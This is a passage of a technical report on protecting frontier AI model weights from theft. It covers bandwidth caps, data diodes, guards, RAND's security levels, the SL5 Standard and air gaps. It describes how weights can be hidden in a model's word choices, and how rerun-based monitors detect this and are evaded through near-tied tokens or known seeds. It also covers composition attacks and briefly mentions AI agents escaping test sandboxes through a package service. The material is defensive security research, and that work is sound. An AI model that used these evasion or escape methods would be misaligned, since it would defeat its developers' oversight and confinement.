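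The ten bits in the title refer to a more extreme method, in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempts a problem and then asks the larger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Only the ten bits of answers need to cross the boundary. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had got wrong, this corrected 23–72% of the answers on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. However, Haiku corrected 19–67% and about 7–36% when it answered its own questions, so the ten bits from Opus seem to have added little to the benefit of a second attempt. Brief rewriting is the better-supported reason to expect that text-only caps can be set lower.

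### Smaller models and multiple exits

A cap protects a small model less than a large one. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and could be sent out in under 19 days at 1 megabit per second, or in about 28 hours after 16-fold compression. Smaller models also tend to produce more output relative to their size, because companies train them to be cheap to run and then use them heavily. Redwood Research acknowledged that its proposal might be notably less effective or more costly for smaller models. If a cluster holds both large and small models, a cap chosen for the flagship model leaves the smaller ones exposed, and the developer has to lower the cap or house the smaller models separately.

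The limit also has to apply to the total across all connections. A thousand connections capped at 1 megabit per second each can together send a gigabit per second, enough to copy out the checkpoint in 4.4 hours. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a 2024 catalogue of ways to manage AI risks, rate limits are effective only if they cover every output connection of every place that stores the weights. For a training cluster, the limit must therefore cover the management network, the backup system and any research cluster with its own copy.

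Where a model serves the public, the exits number in the millions. Brown and colleagues considered an attacker who has taken over the servers that run the model and hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts under the attacker's control. They assumed up to 200,000 such accounts, a tenth of each answer available for hidden data, and a model with 1.8 trillion weights. Their figures imply these times:

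| What each account receives per day | Weights as stored | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |

Judging by the tests on Qwen2-1.5B, 32-fold compression would noticeably damage the model, so the last column is a pessimistic case. The type of output matters at least as much as compression. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that turn its text into speech or pictures, so that the servers under the tight limit only have to send out text.

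### Moving checkpoints and misuse on the spot

Some legitimate transfers are as large as the theft a cap is meant to prevent. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* describes a limit that still permits regular backups but makes copying slow enough to detect. These aims conflict for frontier weights, because if a thief needs six months to send a checkpoint, a legitimate backup over the same link also takes six months.

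A developer could exempt one fast link for backups and transfers between sites, but anyone who gained control of that link could ignore the cap. At 100 gigabits per second, a 2-terabyte checkpoint would cross it in 160 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues allow no such exemption for Weight Enclaves. They require transfers above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, which replaces a network risk with the risk of a lost or stolen drive. Their one example for training across several sites, which they call speculative, has the sites exchange gradients on disks once a day. Current methods exchange gradients at every step, so a developer that depends on multi-site training would find this objection the hardest to overcome.

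An intruder may also not need to steal the weights. Redwood Research pointed out that someone who controls the servers could run the model there, without the developer's monitoring, and send out only the answers. A cap of 1 megabit per second would hardly restrict that. The developer can at least end such misuse by removing the intruder, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

### Weights hidden in a model's answers

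Steganography means hiding data in an innocent-looking message. For example, a compromised server could choose between two equally natural words according to whether the next bit of the weights is 0 or 1. A thief with an account on the service could then collect the bits from answers that look ordinary.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking for this by running the model again. For each new token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same prompt, model and seed, the server should pick the same tokens every time.

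In this design, a log records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server selects answers at random, repeats the calculation with a trusted copy of the model and compares the tokens. Checking an answer takes much less computing time than generating it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process it in one pass. The server can also check only a sample of messages. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

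Honest runs do not match perfectly, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. This sometimes changes which of two closely matched tokens is chosen. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were open to this variation. A thief who wants to pass the check has to hide data within it. If the verifier would accept any of A tokens at some position, the choice can carry at most log₂(A) bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two.

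The experiments used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens, and four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the ceiling on leakage fell below 0.5% of the information that the text could otherwise carry, so a thief would need more than 200 times as long to steal the same amount of data. Real attacks would probably leak less, because the ceiling is derived from all the tokens that the verifier would accept.

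Two figures in the paper need correcting or interpreting. The abstract gives a false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged, of less than 10⁻² (1%), but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent (0.01%). The second is probably right because the paper's graphs show the rate in percent. Among a million honest tokens, the system would flag 10,000 at the first rate and 100 at the second. The paper also says that a 1-terabyte model would take about one day to leave through "1000Gb" of daily traffic, and more than 200 days with verification. "Gb" normally means gigabits, but 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days without verification. The example works if "Gb" means gigabytes here.

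The slowdowns from verification and a cap multiply. If all outbound traffic were verified text and this slowed copying 200-fold, the transfer that takes 185 days at 1 megabit per second would take about a century. A copy compressed 16-fold would still take about six years.

That calculation depends on demanding assumptions about the intruder, who may control the server that runs the model but not the verification server, the logs, the seeds or the choice of which answers to check. An intruder who can pick the seeds can send data through them while every token looks correct. The method also covers only text that a model generates, but a training cluster sends out logs and measurements that nobody can reproduce by running the model again. It would be most useful there for models that researchers consult from outside the boundary.

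### Leaks too slow to notice

The 2025 design scores individual tokens and leaves the developer to decide how many suspicious ones should cause an alarm. That threshold is hard to set. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, 250 honest answers of 300 tokens each would produce seven or eight false flags, while a patient thief can avoid putting conclusive evidence in any single answer.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a monitor that adds up evidence across answers in a running score, which starts at 1. The score can rise when an answer contains a token that differs from the rerun, especially where the rerun had a clear favourite and rounding is unlikely to explain the difference. Answers without such a token lower the score. The monitor raises an alarm at 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is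 below 1%, however long it runs, provided that the prompts, model and software remain like those used to calibrate it.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two attackers on four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. One attacker could not see the random numbers, and the monitor caught it in every stream, typically within 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. For comparison, they also applied a simple rule to the 2025 token scores, raising an alarm at the first token rated dangerous. That rule missed the attacker every time and raised an alarm on every honest stream. The 2025 paper had not proposed this rule, but the result shows that its token scores are not a usable alarm by themselves.

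The other attacker knew the seed and hid data only where two tokens were almost tied. Detection depended on the model and the speed of the leak. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every leak of 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. Even without an attacker, reruns of that model differ more often in places where rounding should not matter, which makes leaks harder to detect. Longer monitoring might still have exposed some of them.

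The missed leaks would be a very slow way to steal data in bulk. At 0.030 bits per token, even a checkpoint compressed to 125 gigabytes would need about 33 trillion tokens, which is more than 30 years of continuous text at 1 megabit per second. But a typical 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen answers. Sent without concealment, it would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in a fraction of a millisecond. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attack in which a thief could copy an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system, then steal only the key from the main one. A cap on the cluster would not slow the copying of that backup. The keys therefore need their own protection, and Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerators in a Weight Enclave to store theirs in a secure component that the host computer cannot read.

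## What can a one-way data diode do for a cluster that holds weights?

A data diode lets data cross a link in only one direction, whereas a bandwidth cap limits how fast data can leave a cluster. Because the diode's restriction is physical, an intruder who controls every computer on both sides still can't reverse it. The guarantee covers only that link, though, and much of the work on a training cluster needs traffic in both directions.

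### A fibre with no way back

An ordinary fibre connection has a light source and a detector at each end, with one path for light in each direction. A data diode keeps only the path from sender to receiver. The receiving side has a detector but no light source connected to the link, so no software change can make it send a signal back. A one-way firewall rule doesn't guarantee this, because the firewall's hardware can still transmit both ways.

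Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built a diode from about $70 of parts, while commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000. They joined two media converters, small boxes that turn electrical network signals into light, and taped over the receiver's transmitting port. The sending converter would not work without light on its input, so they used a splitter to feed some of its own light back to it.

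Their test setup also had an ordinary two-way cable between the same two computers, which they used to automate the experiments. That did no harm in a laboratory, but a similar cable in a data center would make the diode pointless. An intruder may also be able to go around the diode if administrators connect the servers on both sides to one management network. ST Engineering's *CyberTransporter5 Datasheet*, which describes a commercial diode, lists a separate management port for each of its servers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), a set of government security rules, tells operators to manage such equipment over a path isolated from every network the equipment connects.

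### Sending without acknowledgements

Most network software depends on replies. Under TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers, the sender requests a connection and waits for the receiver to accept. The receiver then acknowledges the data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything that went missing. Over a diode, the sender never receives a reply to its request, so the transfer never starts.

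A pair of proxies solves this. The proxy on the sending side accepts an ordinary connection from the source and itself acknowledges the data. It then sends the data across the fibre in UDP packets, which need no reply. The proxy on the receiving side reassembles the data and opens a new connection to the destination. The source therefore gets its confirmation as soon as the sending proxy has the data, whether or not the destination ever receives it.

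A lost packet cannot be recovered unless the sender has prepared for the loss. Story and den Besten measured packet loss by sending 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data 10,000 times in each configuration. On Linux, 99.99% of the losses in their baseline tests happened because the receiving program read packets too slowly and its buffer overflowed. The losses also came in bursts. Netcat, a common networking tool with no protection against loss, delivered the data intact only 93.89% of the time.

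The simplest protection against packet loss is to send everything more than once. Pydiode, a program by Story and den Besten, groups packets into chunks of 100 and sends each chunk twice, so a transfer can survive losing 100 packets in a row. At the end it sends a digest, a short fingerprint of the whole transfer, which lets the receiver detect a failure.

Error-correcting codes can achieve the same protection with less extra data. In the simplest version, the sender follows packets A and B with a third packet, A ⊕ B, which has a 1 wherever A and B differ and a 0 elsewhere. If A is lost, the receiver can rebuild it:

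B ⊕ (A ⊕ B) = A

Lidi, a program from the French cybersecurity agency, uses a more powerful code. With its default of 2% extra data, 99.29% of transfers succeeded, and with 50%, all 10,000 did. It needed so much because the losses were clustered, and a code can't repair a block that has lost more packets than the extra data can replace.

A perfect record over 10,000 trials is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. A dataset of 80 terabytes, or 20 trillion tokens of plain text, would take 640,000 transfers of this size, and about 190 of them could fail at that rate. The operator would need to number the pieces, check each digest on arrival and resend missing pieces. If someone inside the cluster reads out the missing numbers over the telephone, the call is also a return channel, though a very slow one.

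### How fast are current products?

BAE Systems lists diodes that run at 100 megabits, 1 gigabit and 10 gigabits per second. The two slower models are certified at EAL7+ under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, with standard levels from 1 to 7. The 10-gigabit model has no such certificate. ST Engineering advertises a 10-gigabit link certified at EAL4+, but says each link transfers files at only 500 megabits to 1 gigabit per second.

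Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Talon One* describes a 1-gigabit diode on a single card and recommends Talon Torrent, which reaches 100 gigabits per second, for buyers who need more speed. Oakdoor's *Enabling Secure Browse Down* describes a 10-gigabit diode that also checks the structure of the data passing through it.

| Diode | Speed | 80 terabytes of training text | One 2-terabyte checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
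| BAE Systems, slowest model | 100 megabits per second | 74 days | 44 hours |
| Home-built, using lidi with 50% extra data | 620 megabits per second | 12 days | 7 hours |
| ST Engineering, file transfers on one link | 500 megabits to 1 gigabit per second | 7 to 15 days | 4 to 9 hours |
| BAE Systems, fastest EAL7+ model | 1 gigabit per second | 7 days | 4.4 hours |
| Oakdoor, enterprise model | 10 gigabits per second | 18 hours | 27 minutes |
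| Owl Cyber Defense, Talon Torrent | 100 gigabits per second | 1.8 hours | Under 3 minutes |

The times assume that the link runs continuously at the stated speed. Most of the speeds come from vendors, which do not publish reliability data, according to Story and den Besten. Even so, diodes are probably fast enough for text. Video is harder, because a petabyte takes about nine days at 10 gigabits per second, but an operator can run several diodes in parallel. The last column matters if the diode points outward, because a faster link shortens the time a theft would take.

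### Pointing the diode inward

Classified networks often use diodes to bring in information from less sensitive systems. A NATO product catalogue lists *SINA OneWay H* as a diode for moving data from lower to higher classifications. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of New Zealand's government security manual, gives their purpose as protecting the higher-classified system.

The reasoning goes back to the Bell–LaPadula model of 1973, a mathematical account of how secrets move through computer systems. If no information can leave a system, its secrets stay inside even when an attacker controls the whole system. A diode that only lets data into the cluster protects the weights in this way, but only on the link where it is installed.

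A data diode does not protect a cluster from malicious content in the data it lets in. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, considered an AI terminal that receives data over a one-way channel and sends nothing back over any network. A malicious file could still exploit a flaw in the program that decodes it, exhaust the machine's resources or replace the model's weights with poisoned ones. Their defence is to check a cryptographic signature on each item before any other software opens it.

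They argue that, with that check in place, a remote attacker cannot reach the terminal. They classify a compromised sender as a supply-chain threat instead of a remote attack, so the argument depends on trusting whoever signs and sends the data. That is reasonable for a terminal with a single supplier. But a training cluster takes in text from huge numbers of websites, and a signature on that text shows only that the developer's own screening system approved it.

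If malicious code gets through an inward diode, its makers can send it further instructions, but they can't use that link to see what it has found or whether it is working. Theft usually requires a return path, but sabotage doesn't, because the attacker can build the instructions into the code beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similarly limited benefit, saying that a diode makes it harder to break in and take data out over the *same* path. If the cluster has another connection for its logs, an attacker can try to get in through the diode and take data out through that connection.

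### Pointing the diode outward

Industrial plants usually have the opposite priority. A nuclear plant wants engineers in the office to see temperatures and pressures, but no one on the office network, including an intruder, should be able to send commands to the control systems. An outward diode lets the readings out and blocks commands from coming in. This follows the Biba integrity model, in which a system that receives nothing from less trustworthy systems can't be corrupted by them. According to Story and den Besten, US nuclear regulations mention diodes frequently.

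Operators seldom publicise attacks that a diode stopped, so the clearest example is a plant that lacked one where it was needed. In January 2003, the Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the company's firewall. It spread from the office network to the plant network and disabled a safety monitoring display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down at the time.

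An outward diode between the plant and office networks would have blocked the worm. A diode on the company's main internet connection would not have helped, because the worm came in through the contractor's line. Slammer fit in a single UDP packet and needed no reply, so an inward diode that simply forwarded packets would have let it through, but a proxy that accepted only expected file types would have rejected it.

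A diode that only lets data out of a cluster blocks remote commands, which makes sabotage harder, but an intruder already inside can send the checkpoint out through it in hours or minutes. To protect the weights, the developer needs to add a control such as a bandwidth cap or a filter that accepts only messages in a fixed format.

Suppose that the filter passes 100 measurements every ten seconds, each a 32-bit number, and nothing else:

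100 × 32 bits ÷ 10 seconds = 320 bits per second

An intruder who replaced every measurement with a piece of the weights would need about 1,600 years to send 2 terabytes, or a century if they first compressed the file 16-fold. But a 256-bit encryption key would easily fit into the first ten seconds. The filter also has to control timing and packet headers, because an intruder could hide data in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that removes both kinds of hidden channel, as well as variations in the signal itself. The gateway is meant to let an outside party verify what a cluster is doing without giving its operator a covert way to send out results, but the same cleaning would be useful on an outward diode.

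### Which traffic fits which direction?

Most of the six kinds of traffic that cross a training cluster's boundary have a natural direction.

| Traffic | Suitable diode | What the developer still has to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Inward | Poisoned or malicious content |
| Code and packages | Inward | Signatures, testing and missing packages |
| Logins | Neither by itself | Commands go in and screens come out |
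| Monitoring logs | Outward | Weights hidden in the logs |
| Model outputs | Outward | Prompts need a separate way in, and answers can hide weights |
| Checkpoints | Outward, but with no protection from theft | A separate, closely guarded transfer |

Bringing in code takes more rearranging than the table suggests. A machine normally requests a package when it needs one, but an inward diode blocks the request. The developer therefore has to keep a copy of the package library inside the cluster and push updates to it, including packages nobody has asked for yet. If a researcher needs a missing package, someone outside has to learn about it another way and send it in.

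Interactive work is the least suited to a diode. A researcher who investigates a failed run types a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, perhaps hundreds of times a day. Inference has the same pattern, with a prompt going in and an answer coming out. A developer can batch some of this work by sending in experiments in the evening and collecting the results in the morning, but even batches need a link in each direction.

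### Two diodes and a guard

Putting an inward diode next to an outward one restores two-way communication. Each link still works in only one direction, but an attacker can send commands through one and receive weights through the other. The diodes no longer physically prevent weights from leaving, so any remaining protection depends on the devices that check the traffic.

A cross-domain guard does this checking. It takes each item apart, compares it with a list of rules and passes on only what they allow. An inbound guard might accept only signed job requests, and an outbound one only short plain-text results. For secret and top-secret networks, the Australian Signals Directorate requires isolated paths for upward and downward traffic, each checked independently. It also requires "protocol breaks", where the system ends one connection and starts a new one, so that no connection runs straight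 through.

Diodes remain useful in this arrangement because they force traffic through the guards in a fixed order. If an attacker takes over the guard on the inward path, its diode still stops them from sending weights out that way, so they have to defeat the outward guard as well. Vendors sell the combination as a single product. Oakdoor offers a box with an import diode, an export diode and two servers, and Owl Cyber Defense's *Fusion V5* (2021) fits two guards and four diodes into a unit less than five centimetres high.

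A developer that buys a diode still has to decide what it should let through. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) warned that a diode with no additional checks does not amount to cross-domain security. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly rejects the idea of a single appliance that eliminates risk, and treats the boundary as a series of functions that build confidence in the data step by step. The NCSC is also retiring its older design patterns for importing and exporting data, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, so a developer shouldn't simply copy an established government design.

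Guards are better at checking form than meaning. A guard can confirm that a message is 500 characters of plain English, but the choice of words could still encode part of a checkpoint. A guard also reads files from potential attackers, which exposes it to the same kinds of software flaws that let OpenAI's agents through a package service in 2026. A guard with a small program and a narrow set of rules is much harder to attack, which is the main reason to build the rest of the system around simple messages.

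### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) takes that idea furthest. It proposes a purpose-built facility for running trained models at SL5, RAND's highest security level. The design has to protect the weights, the algorithms, and the models' inputs and outputs from theft and manipulation.

The facility is divided into strictly separated partitions, or "realms". One-way diodes control the flow of data, and the realms communicate through formally verified protocols. Partitioning keeps the software that handles outside input away from the weights. In such a design, a question could enter through an inward diode and pass through a partition that checks its format before reaching the accelerators. The answer could leave through a different partition and an outward diode. An attacker who took over the first partition with a malicious question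 would find no weights there.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system obeys a stated rule in every possible case, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tries. For a protocol between realms, the rule might be that the weight partition releases only answers of permitted length and format. Proving this would rule out whole classes of programming error in the guard. Weights could still be hidden in a correctly formatted answer unless the rule also covered that, and a hardware fault could still cause a violation because the proof depends on the hardware working correctly.

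Proofs of this kind become harder as systems grow, so RAND wants each component to have only the features the facility needs. It calls this "concept-to-circuit" because the same security argument covers everything from the site's purpose down to its electronics. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar choices in a March 2026 presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses to avoid and works out what each part of a system must never do. They then repeatedly removed steps and features the data center didn't need.

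Comer and Young's result was a custom-built site with fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, very few staff, and users who can tolerate delays and interruptions. They compare it to a factory. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside", which counts against the usual plan of securing an existing cluster one layer at a time.

RAND says developers can build its secure inference centers today with proven technologies. In 2024, it wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. The narrower task probably explains much of the difference, because an inference center runs one finished model with software that rarely changes. RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototypes, so its claim is about the available technology, not a facility that somebody has already built and attacked.

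RAND acknowledges that the design's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would not suit a public chatbot with millions of users and frequent updates.

### What changes for training

Fixed software is the hardest of these conditions for a training cluster to meet. Researchers change the model's architecture, the training code and the data mixture, sometimes several times a day. A proof about one version of a program may not hold for the next, and a developer that had to formally verify every experiment would run very few.

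A developer can still freeze the software at the boundary, because the proxies and guards don't need to change when the training code does, as long as the message format stays the same. Verifying those components would protect the weights even if the code inside the cluster were full of mistakes, but it would not protect the training run from sabotage by that code.

Thiergart and colleagues accommodate changing code by separating experiments from weights. Only tested and signed code may run in a Weight Enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. Researchers do rapid prototyping in a surrounding network, itself cut off from the outside, where experiments run in confined environments without direct access to the protected weights. The design sets a hard limit on the rate of the enclave's outbound traffic rather than restricting its direction. This suits research better than a single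 diode would, because a capped link can carry commands in and small results out.

In one respect, training suits diodes better than inference does, because most of its traffic is incoming data and a long run with stable code needs to send out little except measurements. Diodes become a problem when something breaks and engineers have to restart the run from an earlier checkpoint or exclude a bad batch of data. An inbound guard could accept a short list of such commands, each with a few numeric parameters, and reject everything else. Engineers would still need full access to fix unfamiliar faults, and would have to work inside the boundary to do so.

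Training across several sites rules out diodes more firmly, because the sites have to exchange gradients in both directions. A pair of diodes could carry the gradients, but would also leave a fast path for stealing a checkpoint. Diodes are most useful for a run that stays in one building, with its code largely settled and its engineers on site.

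## What would a full air gap around frontier training require?

A full air gap removes every link between the cluster and the outside world, including a pair of diodes with guards. RAND and the SL5 Task Force have both designed isolated environments for frontier training, but both designs keep a few network connections. The label "air-gapped" therefore doesn't show which connections such a design allows.

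### What counts as an air gap?

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called "airgap" an "underspecified term" that plays down the compromises in isolating connected systems. Model weights are useful only when loaded onto working machines, unlike secrets that can stay offline almost permanently, such as the master keys behind website certificates or the "cold wallets" that store cryptocurrency. Even before a model reaches customers, researchers need its weights on their training infrastructure, where anyone who steals a researcher's credentials may be able to reach them.

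OpenAI preferred "flexible network isolation", which lets AI systems work offline, separated from the internet and other untrusted networks. It wanted similar protection for management networks but accepted that administrators need some access. It did not propose isolating every system this way, because some tools have to be internet-facing.

The criticism is fair, but "flexible isolation" is no more precise than "air gap". In 2026, OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct internet access, but its agents got out through a shared package service. A useful description of an isolated network has to list every connection and what each one can carry.

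Thiergart and colleagues call their outer network air-gapped, although it may include several data centers and remote offices joined by encrypted links. They also call the Weight Enclaves inside it air-gapped, although each enclave has a capped connection that lets code in and results out. On the strict definition, the enclaves are not air-gapped, and the outer network is air-gapped only if the encrypted links count as part of the network.

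Unlike a cable inside one building, an encrypted link between sites crosses ground that other people control. Someone who taps it can't read the data but can still measure the traffic, cut the line or attack the encryption device. Each extra site also adds places from which an intruder can reach the isolated network. An intruder at a desk in the San Francisco office, for example, is inside the air gap without having entered the data center.

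### RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5

RAND's 2024 security levels introduce isolation in stages. At Security Level 3 (SL3), an isolated room is one of three approved ways for engineers to work directly with weights. Up to 50 people may run any code there, because the computers have no outside connections and storage devices may not enter or leave. This assumes that people can't carry out much data in their heads or on paper.

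At the next two levels, isolation applies to the stored weights themselves.

| Measure | SL4 | SL5, isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Network connections | A few defined connections, through simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary code | None, except for "production-critical uses" |
| Outbound limit | About 5% of the weights' size per year, over all network connections | 50 gigabytes per month, by all routes |
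| Removable media | No digital devices in or near the protected area | Encrypted, easily destroyed media that hold at most 1% of the weights; several people approve each removal |
| Physical access | No one person or pair can enter without further approval | Nobody may work on the system alone |
| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

For a 2-terabyte checkpoint, the SL4 limit comes to 100 gigabytes a year:

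100 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 25 kilobits per second

RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a cluster at SL5 would still have to keep its network connections within the SL4 limit. Most of the 50 gigabytes a month that SL5 allows out, or 600 gigabytes a year, would therefore have to leave on approved media. The allowance does not depend on the size of the model, and a checkpoint compressed 16-fold, to 125 gigabytes, would fit into two and a half months' worth. Protection would then depend on whether the people approving each removal could recognise pieces of the weights among legitimate research results.

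For SL4, RAND also recommends waiting at least 24 hours between proposing and approving any change to the code through which people access the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

As an alternative to the isolated network at SL5, RAND describes special hardware modules that can run and fine-tune a model but can never release its weights. RAND knew of no such modules in 2024, and expected training to take place in an isolated network. Even there, an air gap would be at most one of the eight layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other seven fail.

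### The SL5 Standard from the outside in

The SL5 Standard is a more detailed plan, but an early one. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still listed it as version 0.1 after an update on 4 June.

Its outermost layer is the SL5 Network, which is not connected to any external network. Developers use it to build, train and internally run their most sensitive models, which the standard calls "covered models". The network does not serve the public. All of its equipment, including researchers' workstations, must be in "Red Zones", rooms built to parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for facilities that hold its most sensitive information.

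A Red Zone has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, soundproofing and normally no windows. People enter through two interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. The standard also calls for shielding against radio leaks. The parts of ICD 705 that apply depend on whether the developer wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, escape attempts by models and the theft of research ideas. These building rules are still developing. NIST (2026) listed a July workshop presentation by the Task Force's Luis Cosio on "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for frontier AI data centers.

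The **Weight Enclaves** inside the SL5 Network hold the systems that train covered models, fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose), run them or study their internal workings. Everything else, including less sensitive models, stays outside the enclaves. The cap under SC-7(10) applies to each enclave's outbound connection.

Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. A signature is a value that the developer calculates from a program using a secret key. If anyone alters the program, the signature no longer matches and the machine will not run it. Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators to check signatures and protect their memory from the host computer, which current commercial chips do not fully achieve.

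Signatures don't prevent an attacker from misusing approved programs. One program might copy a block of memory, and another might write a block of memory to a log. An attacker could run the first and then the second to write weights to the log. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and suggest either allowing programs to run only in an approved order or combining them into larger units that the developer has checked as a whole. They say it is an open question whether these methods are feasible for real training workloads.

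A developer may have several enclaves, each within one building, but may not connect them directly over a network. Large transfers between them therefore use encrypted physical media.

The staging area for incoming data is physically separate from the internal systems. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify how data enters the SL5 Network after screening. Having a courier carry it in on a disk would preserve the air gap in the strict sense. An inward data diode would be faster but would still be a network connection.

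The permitted links between sites pass through at least two encryptors in series, made by different suppliers. The sending site encrypts the data twice, once with each device, and the receiving site reverses both steps. If an attacker finds a flaw in one supplier's device, the other still protects the data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this the "Rule of Two". It works less well if both devices use the same chip or software library, because one flaw could then affect both.

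Each encryptor needs validation at Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption equipment. When traffic from a Weight Enclave leaves a Red Zone, the cable also has to run through a hardened conduit with alarms. Intelligence facilities need this only for unencrypted traffic, so the SL5 Standard is stricter here than the government rules it is modeled on.

### Adding a training dataset

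Suppose a developer buys 80 terabytes of text, or about 20 trillion tokens. The supplier delivers it to the staging area, where software scans it for poisoned training examples, malicious code and text designed to manipulate a model. Images, audio, video, prompts and configuration files need the same screening, because a model might process any of them.

Human reviewers then look at what the software has flagged. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the dataset contains 20 billion documents. Flagging just 0.1% of them would produce 20 million for review:

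20 million documents × 1 minute ÷ 60 ≈ 333,000 hours

That is about 170 years of full-time work for one person. Thiergart and colleagues therefore let developers review a sample large enough to check that the screening works. A developer could then discard the remaining flagged documents with little loss if they were ordinary web text. Discarding part of a software library would be harder, because the rest might not run without it.

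Couriers could bring the cleared text in on a handful of large hard drives. The drives should not come back out, since someone inside could have copied weights onto them. OpenAI's 2024 proposal anticipated bans on carrying storage devices in and out, along with rules for destroying data. A delivered drive would therefore stay inside or be shredded. Drives also give attackers a way in, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks as an attack method.

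The dataset moves from the SL5 Network into the Weight Enclave over an internal link. The cap doesn't slow this transfer because it limits only outbound traffic. The developer records which version of the screening software checked the data so that it can rescan the data when the software improves. By then a model may already have trained on the data, and deleting documents from the dataset does not remove what the model learned from them.

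### Changing the training code

An engineer who wants to change the training code starts at a workstation in a Red Zone and can quickly try the change on a smaller, less sensitive model in the surrounding SL5 Network. Code for the real run needs testing, a security evaluation and a signature before it enters the Weight Enclave. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on covered models, and for operations on the weights, at least one of them must be a specially vetted custodian.

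Faults that appear only at full scale are difficult to debug. On an ordinary cluster, an engineer can open a session on the failing machine, inspect its memory and try several fixes in an afternoon. The enclave allows no interactive coding, so the engineer has to read whatever logs come out, write a diagnostic program, have it tested and signed, and wait for the result. Thiergart and colleagues set no minimum time for this, but if each attempt took 24 hours, the waiting period RAND recommends for more sensitive code, five attempts would take five days.

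A developer can reduce the delay by preparing signed diagnostic tools in advance, but these help only with faults someone has foreseen.

Outside software would add more work. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other packages. A developer would have to either put a very large effort into securing them or build its own replacement. It could do either before switching to an air gap, but researchers would still have to maintain the replacement or wait for reviewed versions of new features.

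### Running an experiment proposed by a model

The SL5 Standard treats automated research as a main use of the outer network. A covered model running in the Weight Enclave might propose testing a new learning method on a small model. The proposal and its code leave the enclave as text. The code runs in a confined physical or virtual machine elsewhere in the SL5 Network, with limited privileges and without full human review. The results return to the covered model, which can use them to plan another experiment.

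At 4 bytes per token, a proposal with 10,000 tokens of plans and code is 40 kilobytes and takes 32 seconds to cross a 10-kilobit-per-second link. If a thousand agents each sent one at once, the last would take almost nine hours to arrive. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only the high-level plan and letting less capable models outside the enclave write the code.

Experiments on the covered model itself are slower. Fine-tuning it requires direct access to the weights, so the code has to run inside the enclave and needs the same testing and signature as human-written code. A model could propose hundreds of experiments in a day, but reviewers might approve only a few. The developer would have to run fewer experiments on its best model, automate the review, or restrict experiments to approved programs with adjustable settings.

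The outer network adds a layer of protection that OpenAI's test systems lacked in July 2026. If model-written code breaks out of its confined machine, it reaches the SL5 Network, which has no internet connection. It could still damage other experiments, tamper with code that somebody later signs, or attack the enclave's boundary, so the confined machines also need strong isolation. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes for workloads that run model-written code and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output.

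### What the isolation costs

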